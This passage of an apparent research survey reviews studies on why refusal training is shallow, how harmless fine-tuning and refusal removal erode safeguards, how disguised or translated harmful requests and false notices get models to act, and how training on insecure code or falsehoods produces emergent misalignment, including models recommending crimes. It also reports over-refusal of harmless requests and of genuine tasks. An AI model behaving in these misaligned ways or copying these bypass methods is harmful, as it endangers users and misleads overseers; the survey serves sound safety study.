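Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also trace the problem to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on. Since these accounts agree, it is likely that shallowness comes at least partly from the training objectives and that adding more refusals of the same kind would not remove it.

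### How harmless training can undo refusals

A model that reliably refuses malicious requests at release may stop doing so after further training. For example, a school might fine-tune an open model on mathematics problems and find that it now writes the scare post it used to refuse. Researchers have repeatedly seen models become less likely to refuse after training on data that contained nothing harmful.

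These losses are surprising because a model has billions of parameters, and earlier work suggests that refusals depend on relatively few of the directions in which those parameters can change. If 1,000 directions out of a billion mattered for safety, only about a millionth of the squared length of a random change to the parameters would lie in those directions. Training on mathematics should then barely affect refusals.

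Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance fails because the direction of training changes as it proceeds. Their theorem needs three conditions:

- Safe behaviour depends on a small set of directions, and even small movements along them damage it.
- At the start, fine-tuning pushes the parameters in directions that barely overlap with that set.
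- The fine-tuning loss is curved in such a way that later steps turn towards the sensitive directions.

If g is the slope of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix describing how that slope changes, the parameters after a short training time t have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

By the second condition, the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. By the third condition, the second term has a component in these directions that grows with the square of time t. Near the starting point, damage to safety grows with the square of the movement in these directions, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴.

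In a hypothetical model with just two parameters, a affects mathematics and s affects refusals. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.1as. At first, the slope in the direction of s is zero, so training changes only a. As a grows, that slope is no longer zero, and s begins to change too. After time t, a is about t and s is about 0.05t². If the damage to refusals is s², it is about 0.0025 at time 1, 0.04 at time 2 and 0.64 at time 4. Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, so refusals could seem to fail suddenly after a period of little change.

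A developer might try to prevent this by blocking movement in the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues point out that those directions shift during training, so a developer who identifies them only at the start would gradually lose that protection.

#### How far the experiments support the theory

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but their proof covers only models that meet their conditions. It also assumes that the model starts with exactly the safe behaviour its developer wants, though they say weaker assumptions would be enough. The proof applies only to an early part of training, whose length is unknown. They measure damage as a fall in the probability of ideal answers, which might be too small to make a model write a scare post it used to refuse.

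They tested parts of the theory on two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned each one either fully or with LoRA, which takes less compute and limits the form of the weight changes. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings for some of the training sets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: full | Llama: LoRA | Llama: full |
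|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on only 100 mathematics problems made Qwen far more harmful. Llama's harmfulness ratings did not rise after LoRA training on mathematics or dialogue summaries, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Fine-tuning therefore often, but not always, made the models less safe in these experiments.

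The researchers confirmed the first condition by showing that safe answers in both models were sensitive to only a few directions. They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along those directions. For full fine-tuning, this measure mostly separated the harmful training sets from the benign ones, though it missed one set of instructions that looked harmless but did a lot of damage. For LoRA, it showed no clear relationship with harmfulness.

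The central claim, that curvature steers training towards the sensitive directions, remains untested. Measuring that curvature required too much computation, and the reported experiments don't measure whether damage grows with the fourth power of time. The overlap score can't replace those tests, because a model would also score highly if training had pushed it in a sensitive direction from the first step.

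*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a somewhat different geometric account, in which fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the later parts of the network that turn it into a refusal. A fine-tuned model might therefore still represent the scare post as harmful but write it anyway. An older explanation is that a few examples in the harmless data push directly against safety. The paper finds that such conflicts are enough to weaken refusals, but that refusals can also weaken without them.

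## Experiments on how far the training carries over

Researchers study how far refusal training carries over to new requests by training a model on known examples and testing it on requests that differ from those examples in a controlled way. Most of these experiments use open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Distance from the training examples

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, measured how refusals become less common as requests become less like the training examples. They fine-tuned three open models to refuse 47 disguised harmful requests, on subjects such as cyberattacks, hate speech and misinformation, repeating the requests until each model had been trained on 1,600 examples. They then gave each model 2,999 other disguised requests, ten times each, and used another model to classify whether each response was a refusal.

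To measure distance, they recorded the activity inside the original model as it read each request and summarised it as a list of numbers, φ. The distance of a test request x from the training set is

z(x) = min over training requests q of ‖φ(x) − φ(q)‖

which is the straight-line distance to the nearest training request. The last two columns of the table come from curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results. All figures are percentages of requests refused.

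| Model | Average before training | Average after | Nearest requests, after | Farthest requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9 | 80.8 | 100 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 85.6 | 96 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.5 | 73.6 | 87 | 26 |

The averages overstate how well the training worked, because the researchers deliberately chose most of the test requests to be close to the training set. On the requests farthest from the training set, Llama and Qwen refused no more often after training than they had on average before it, but Mistral did improve on distant requests. Each model refused at most one of 30 harmless requests, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything.

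The size of the drop depends on how distance is measured. With a measure that uses only the activity at the last token of the request, Llama's refusal rate falls from 89% to 49%. The curves also show refusal rates only after training, so the drop may be partly because the models were already less likely to refuse the far requests before training.

The title refers to a game in which a tester sends harmful requests and a trainer patches the model after each round. In the simplest version, the tester has five requests spaced evenly around a circle, at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. The trainer can make a variant of any request by moving it a third of the way round, and training on a request covers everything within a distance ε of it. A variant of the request at 0 lands at 1/3, 1/15 away from the request at 2/5. If ε is greater than 1/15, training on the variant covers a request that the tester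 has not yet sent, and the trainer can cover all five in three rounds. If ε is smaller, the variants don't cover any other requests, and the trainer needs five rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed public test can't distinguish a genuine fix from a memorised patch.

### Rewording and translation

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that models that refused direct harmful requests often complied when the requests were reworded in a simple way. They also found that one model learned to refuse the reworded requests once its training included some of them.

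Some later models do much better. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful English requests into a test in 60 languages. They automatically translated and paraphrased each request, and generated localised versions that mention, for example, an organisation from the user's own country. They also wrapped some requests in text meant to disguise them, and wrote harmless requests that followed the same wording. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model carried out and, in the last column, the percentage of undisguised harmless ones that it refused.

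| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Disguised | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | <0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 30.9 | 5.3 |
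| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS refused almost all harmful requests, however they were worded. Apertus 1.5 refused nearly all of the plain requests in every language but carried out a quarter of the disguised ones, so training that carries over to new languages may still fail on new wording. The disguises differ from the 2024 rewording, so the results don't show how these models would respond to it.

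Results in English did not reliably predict results in other languages. Olmo carried out none of the original English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama did worst in English. Neuwinger and colleagues report that localised requests revealed failures that merely translated ones had not. On average, though, every model in the table carried out fewer localised requests than translated ones.

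GPT-OSS was safe, but it also refused many harmless requests. The true rate of these refusals is probably lower than the measured 31.8%, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels and thought some of the requests still sounded harmful.

These are finished models with different training, so comparing them can't show how training in one language affects a model's behavior in another. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested that directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had removed and used DPO to teach them to refuse again, varying the set of languages in the training examples. They then tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The "larger" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller"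 ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The figures are percentages of requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Languages of the training examples | 8B: larger | 8B: smaller | 70B: larger | 70B: smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
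| All 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English is still not enough. This is true of the 70B model, which gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests after English-only training. But the 8B model did better in the smaller languages when trained only in English than when trained in all 12 languages.

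The full set also contained 12 times as many examples as the English one, so the 70B model's improvement may be due partly to quantity. Both models had also learned to refuse in several languages before that behaviour was removed. English examples may have restored some of it, which would be easier than teaching it from scratch.

Carry-over also varies between models of similar size. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after safety training only in languages with plentiful text, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests on a multilingual test, and Qwen3 8B to 5.9%. On a second test, Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) proposes adding a term to single-language safety training that aligns the model's internal representations of different languages, so that developers would not need a full set of examples in each language.

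### What later fine-tuning does to refusals

Springer and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the examples used to train the model to refuse.

In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 2 base models ordinary instruction training and safety training on up to 7,774 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on one of two harmless datasets, Alpaca (52,000 general instructions) or SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries).

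To test whether similarity mattered, the researchers compared the internal representation of each safety example with those of the later data. They trained some models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later data, some on the 5,000 least similar, and some on a random 5,000. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on a safety test.

| Safety examples | 7B: before | 7B: after Alpaca | 7B: after SAMSum | 13B: before | 13B: after Alpaca | 13B: after SAMSum |
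|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 71.0 | 49.7 | 85.0 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 9.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| 5,000 at random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 11.3 | 53.3 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 | 10.3 | 48.7 | 70.0 |

After training on the full safety set, the 7B model gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time. Fine-tuning it on harmless data raised that rate to about 30%, which cancelled more than half, but not all, of the benefit of the safety training.

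Models whose safety examples were least similar to the later fine-tuning data kept more of their refusals than those whose examples were most similar. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar data activates the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the parameters that produce refusals. The effect was modest, at 3 to 10 percentage points, and the largest gap overstates it because the 13B models trained on similar examples were already about 6 points more harmful before any fine-tuning. The number of safety examples mattered at least as much. After the same fine-tuning, 7B models trained on only 1,000 safety examples gave harmful answers 45% to 56% of the time.

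As a simple precaution, the researchers mixed safety examples amounting to 3% of the data into the fine-tuning. This worked well on SAMSum, where the fully trained 7B model gave harmful answers only 2.7% of the time. On Alpaca, it lowered the rate from 32.3% to 21.7%.

### Losing refusals in one domain and then in others

A company may want a model to refuse less in one field, such as cybersecurity, so that professionals can use it. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether a developer can remove refusals in one domain without changing them in others. They trained two models to stop refusing either cybersecurity requests or requests in a broad category they call "safety". The table gives the percentage of test requests that each model refused.

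| Domain of the request | Mistral: original | Mistral: cybersecurity removed | Mistral: safety removed | Qwen: original | Qwen: cybersecurity removed | Qwen: safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
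| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals did little to reduce refusals in other domains, except for Mistral's refusals on safety and Qwen's on sensitive content. Removing safety refusals reduced refusals in every other domain. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity fell to 10%, although the training did not cover that subject. Mushtaq and colleagues classify this as emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour.

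Before removing any refusals, the researchers had compared how Mistral represents the domains internally. Its representation of safety overlapped with all the others, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, which matches the pattern of damage. The two interventions are harder to compare in Qwen, because the researchers changed all of its parameters to remove safety refusals but only a limited set to remove cybersecurity refusals.

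They then repeated the safety experiment with refusal examples from the other domains mixed in. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, to 69.5%, but its bias refusals reached only 56.5%. A company that relaxes a model's rules for security professionals would therefore also need to check how the model responds to requests for health disinformation, a domain this study did not test.

### Training refusals from easy to hard

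Researchers have also tried to make refusals carry over to more kinds of requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that the order of training examples in DPO affects how deep refusals go, and also tested whether the order affects refusals of requests unlike those in training.

The method begins by letting the untrained model answer each request. It then scores how easy the example is:

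m = similarity(own answer, safe answer) − similarity(own answer, unsafe answer)

If the model's own reply to the request for a scare post has a similarity of 0.8 to the refusal and 0.3 to the post, m is 0.5 and the example is easy. With similarities of 0.2 and 0.9, m is −0.7 and the example is hard. Training starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones in each of three stages. After each stage, the current model replaces the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison.

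The researchers trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, all with their original refusals removed, and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer:

δ(t) = log π₀(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after it, and both are given the request and the earlier tokens of the unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. This means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the curriculum.

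On three tests with unfamiliar requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, and needless refusals stayed near zero. A simpler version, which added harder examples gradually but used a single stage, lowered the share of harmful answers by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the full version.

The model still gave more harmful answers on kinds of harm that were rare in its training. For kinds that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, the curriculum cut harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5%. For well-covered kinds, it cut them from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three quarters, so the model remained about 1.7 times as likely to give a harmful answer on the rare kinds.

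The gains apply mainly to models that are learning to refuse from scratch. The researchers also applied the curriculum to the ordinary releases of the same models, but these already refused most harmful requests, so there was little left to improve. The researchers had to clean their data first, because a judging model rated 82.2% of the supposedly better answers in one of their two public datasets as unsafe.

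### Training models not to act on false messages

These experiments mostly concern requests that are obviously harmful, but a model can also do harm by believing false information it reads. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can use simulated tools to make payments, send messages or change a calendar. The user shows the model a notice, perhaps one falsely announcing that a vaccination clinic has moved, and asks it to take the action the notice calls for.

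The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal to act, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the correct action. They trained a control version only on genuine notices. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked false claims and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. In half the tests, the model first had to rate how credible the message was.

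| Test | False messages acted on: untrained | False: trained on genuine only | False: trained on both | Genuine requests done: trained on genuine only | Genuine: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

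Training on invented notices carried over to real attacks, but much of the protection depended on first asking the models to rate each message's credibility. Without that step, Llama still acted on 70.9% of the false messages, and its results varied so much between training runs that the benefit could be due to chance. Gemma kept more protection without it, but when it did rate messages first, it also failed to carry out 16% of the genuine requests. Training only on genuine notices made both models act on almost any message. The tools were the same in training and testing, so the study doesn't show whether the caution would extend to new tools.

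Kanaan and colleagues report how this training changed the models' actions but not how it changed their trust in the messages, so the models may have become better judges or only more reluctant to act. Their other experiments show that a model's actions may not match its trust in a message. Before any such training, the five tested models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had themselves rated untrustworthy. A short warning about misinformation made all five better at rating false notices below genuine ones, yet Qwen3 14B still acted on 97% of the false ones. The same warning reduced the share of false notices that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests the model carried out from 89% to 48%.

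### Changing which behaviour a model shows

Training may fail to carry over because it changes when a model behaves in a certain way and leaves its other behaviours intact. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, treats a model as a mixture of policies, meaning ways of responding. In symbols, this can be written as

π(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) πₖ(y | x)

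where each πₖ is one way of responding and wₖ(x) is the weight that the model gives it for the request x. Suppose a model has one policy that refuses scare posts and another that writes them, and starts with a weight of 0.1 on refusing. If training raises that weight to 0.99 for plain English requests only, the model will write the post 1% of the time when asked plainly and 90% of the time otherwise. The policy that writes posts has not changed at all.

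To demonstrate the mechanism, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to give a model such a mixture, and then applied reinforcement learning. They used two sets of questions that differed only in a formatting tag. Reinforcement learning on either set reduced the model's performance on the other set to zero.

The researchers built the mixture on purpose, and they acknowledge that natural failures may look different. Still, their account fits how quickly refusals can disappear. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1,000 safety examples on openly harmful data, the share of harmful answers rose from about 22% to at least 70% within five training steps, which is probably too few for the models to have learned to write such answers.

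### What small open models can tell us about frontier ones

Experiments on small open models can show that something causes a failure in those models, and so which failures developers should test for. They can't show how often a frontier model fails. Wang and colleagues trained on 47 examples, while companies use far more and train in several stages. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that their rebuilt Llama may not reflect such training or the separate safety systems around a commercial chatbot.

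Results also vary with model size in ways that are hard to predict. With Qwen3, the curriculum reduced harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion, with a single run at each size. A team that had tested only the smallest model would probably have abandoned the curriculum. Training in all 12 languages instead of English alone reduced harmful answers in the smaller languages for the 70B Llama but increased them for the 8B one. Among finished models, other factors matter more than size, since Qwen 3.5 27B carried out 0.4% of the translated requests and the similarly sized Olmo 3.1 32B carried out 13.7%.

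The loss of refusals under fine-tuning matters most for open models, which anyone can retrain, and for models that companies let customers fine-tune. An ordinary chatbot user can't change a model's parameters.

Kanaan and colleagues directly compared one commercial model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with four small open models. When they did not ask for a credibility rating, Gemini acted on 48% of the false notices, while the open models acted on 91% to 99%. When they did ask for one, Gemini refused every false request for passwords or payments but still acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, which did not look like scams.

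## Experiments in which models are trained on falsehoods

Mushtaq and colleagues found that removing a model's refusals in one domain can weaken them in others. Researchers have also trained models to give wrong answers on one subject and then looked for changes in their behaviour on others. If a model that learns to state falsehoods also becomes more harmful, truthfulness and harmlessness are probably linked inside it.

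In the first such experiment, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

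The apparent motive for requesting flawed code seemed to affect how the model behaved after training. When users in the training data asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security, the trained model answered the standard test questions normally. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class.

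### Wrong advice in eight domains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to false advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong health answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail and errors that were harder to notice.

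The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 questions on a range of subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

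Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, which never appeared after training on correct answers. Measured misalignment was slightly higher for subtly wrong answers than for obviously wrong ones. The grading may explain this difference, because it discarded satirical answers as incoherent and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

Loss of refusals can't explain the misalignment, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers had the same effect, even though the model received only scores and had no wrong answers to copy.

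A realistic training set would contain a few errors among many correct answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports dishonest behaviour with as little as 1% misaligned examples, so the threshold depends heavily on the data and the test.

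Mixing harmful training data with harmless data can also hide the misalignment it causes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. By the same logic, a model trained on data in which only the vaccine answers are wrong might pass a general test but misbehave on prompts that mention vaccines.

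### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a few active features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and weakened it in the misaligned copies, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

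The strongest of the ten features responds mainly to text in which morally questionable characters speak, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the 44 questions did not yet show any misalignment.

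Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including some who give bad advice. Making such a character more prominent is an easy way to make the wrong answers in the training set more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Strengthening the toxic feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while strengthening a feature associated with satire did produce factual errors. Falsehood and malice therefore seem to have partly separate causes inside GPT-4o.

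#### How little correct data reverses it

Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the copy repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good conversation for a similar repair. GPT-4o then did well on the standard questions, but its rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, though still low at 0.41%, when the prompt resembled the original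 coding tasks.

### Falsehoods about harmless subjects

Most of the wrong advice in OpenAI's experiment was also dangerous, so the experiment can't show whether the falsehood or the danger caused the damage. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training models on false but harmless answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

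The researchers had the model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In one example, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at the lowest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately and tested it on unrelated questions.

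In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the lower the probability the original model assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training. The correlations were above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, though those trained on trivia lost some.

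The trained models gave wrong answers when they answered freely, but still assigned the highest probability to the true answer when they had to choose from a list. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this "internal inconsistency" and propose that it causes the misalignment.

#### Changing a single fact

Developers update models with new facts, and a model that has learned the old fact may be unable to distinguish a correct update from a falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose 12 facts that Qwen already treated as true, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and trained a separate copy of the model to contradict each one.

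The researchers had a model write the false answers in two ways. For the "instructed" version, they told it to base its answers on a false claim and never admit that the claim was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

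After training, they measured how far the model still favoured the truth. They used a probe, a simple formula that scores statements as more or less true from the model's internal activity:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / standard deviation on unrelated text

If the true statements about the referendum average 1.5 and the false ones average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the surviving belief is 2. If training raises the average for false statements to 2.0, the surviving belief falls to −1, which means the false claim has displaced the true one.

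With the instructed answers, the more a model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it tended to be. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the second set, though both figures are based on only about a dozen facts. Training on the one about Pluto caused more misalignment than the model's remaining belief in the truth would predict.

The immersive answers caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts, although both versions asserted the same falsehood. On several facts the gap was close to zero.

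Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe text, flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any false-fact set, compared with 76% of a set of bad medical advice. It is imprecise, since it also flagged 49% of a set of prudent financial advice. But a better filter for harmful text would probably miss the false-fact answers too, because an answer stating that Britain stayed in the European Union contains nothing harmful.

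### Does disbelief do the damage?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert claims that it still represents as false. On that account, a model trained to say that the HPV vaccine causes infertility would be most dangerous if it still represented that claim as false.

The evidence for this is correlational, and the results of the two experiments are hard to reconcile. In the single-fact experiment, misalignment was greatest where the probe still separated truth from falsehood. In the experiment with five levels, misalignment rose as the training answers became more wrong, even though the probe separated truth from falsehood less well. Only the multiple-choice probabilities were still higher for the true answers. Whether the explanation holds therefore depends on which measure is taken to represent the model's belief.

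Supervised fine-tuning changes a model most when the training answers are improbable to it, so explanations based on disbelief and on surprise would predict much the same results. Dubiński and colleagues varied surprise while keeping the answers false. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using either its own wrong answers or another model's, which were less predictable to it. When the test repeated the instruction used in training, about 12% of answers were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own wrong answers and 22% after training on the other model's. This favours surprise without proving it, because the other model's answers may also have been wrong in different ways.

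The amount of training also affects how misaligned a model becomes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment usually grew as a model fitted its narrow training data more closely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models often stayed aligned if training stopped early, even though they had learned most of the task by then.

Another possibility is that the instructed answers carried **traces of the instruction to deceive**. A simple word-counting classifier could tell instructed from immersive answers 89% of the time, though only 60% of the time on a fact left out of its training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues write that persona vectors, which measure traits such as dishonesty in a model's internal activity, could not tell the two versions apart. But in their appendix, the instructed answers scored higher on sycophancy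 for all seven facts they checked, possibly because the instructions demanded compliance. A model trained on those answers might have learned to imitate a compliant liar, regardless of what it believed about Brexit.

Human-written answers would carry no such traces, but experiments with them have produced conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written data, some of it with naturally occurring errors, and found less than 1% misalignment after excluding models whose answers had become incoherent.

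Damage to the model's general abilities is a weaker explanation. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked for it on two facts. Training on the instructed answers left the model's knowledge within about a point of its original level, but lowered its ability to follow instructions by five to eight points compared with training on the true version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts a general evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, closer questions drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that the researchers had only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Distance helps predict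 which questions will draw harmful answers, but Li and colleagues did not test harmless falsehoods, so their results don't explain why a worse arithmetic error causes more misalignment.

A better test of the disbelief account would train two copies of a model on the same answers, after one copy had come to believe the false claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could also have run a simpler test using the eight of their original 20 facts that they dropped because the model had no prior belief in the true version. Their account predicts that training on falsehoods about these events should cause little misalignment, but they did not try it.

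### Claims that the training text labels as false

Developers also put falsehoods into training data to rebut them. *Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that models can learn to treat claims as true even when the training text labels them as false. If this happens in ordinary post-training, training on answers that repeat "the HPV vaccine causes infertility" before rebutting it could make a model more likely to assert the claim.

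This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning makes the whole answer more probable, including the words of any claim it quotes. The model should learn that those words follow a phrase such as "it is false that", but it might still produce them without that phrase in other contexts.

The risk probably depends on where the false claim appears. If developers train only on the answer, the model doesn't learn to produce a myth that the user states. A cautious developer could leave the myth in the user's question and begin the answer with what the studies found. A controlled experiment could test whether this prevents the problem.

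### Dishonesty without other harm

A single misalignment score can't show whether truthfulness and harmlessness decline together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately. They trained eight open models on 13 sets of data known to cause emergent misalignment, including wrong mathematics, wrong financial advice and insecure code, and excluded test questions from the same domain as the training. For each behaviour they calculated

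Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

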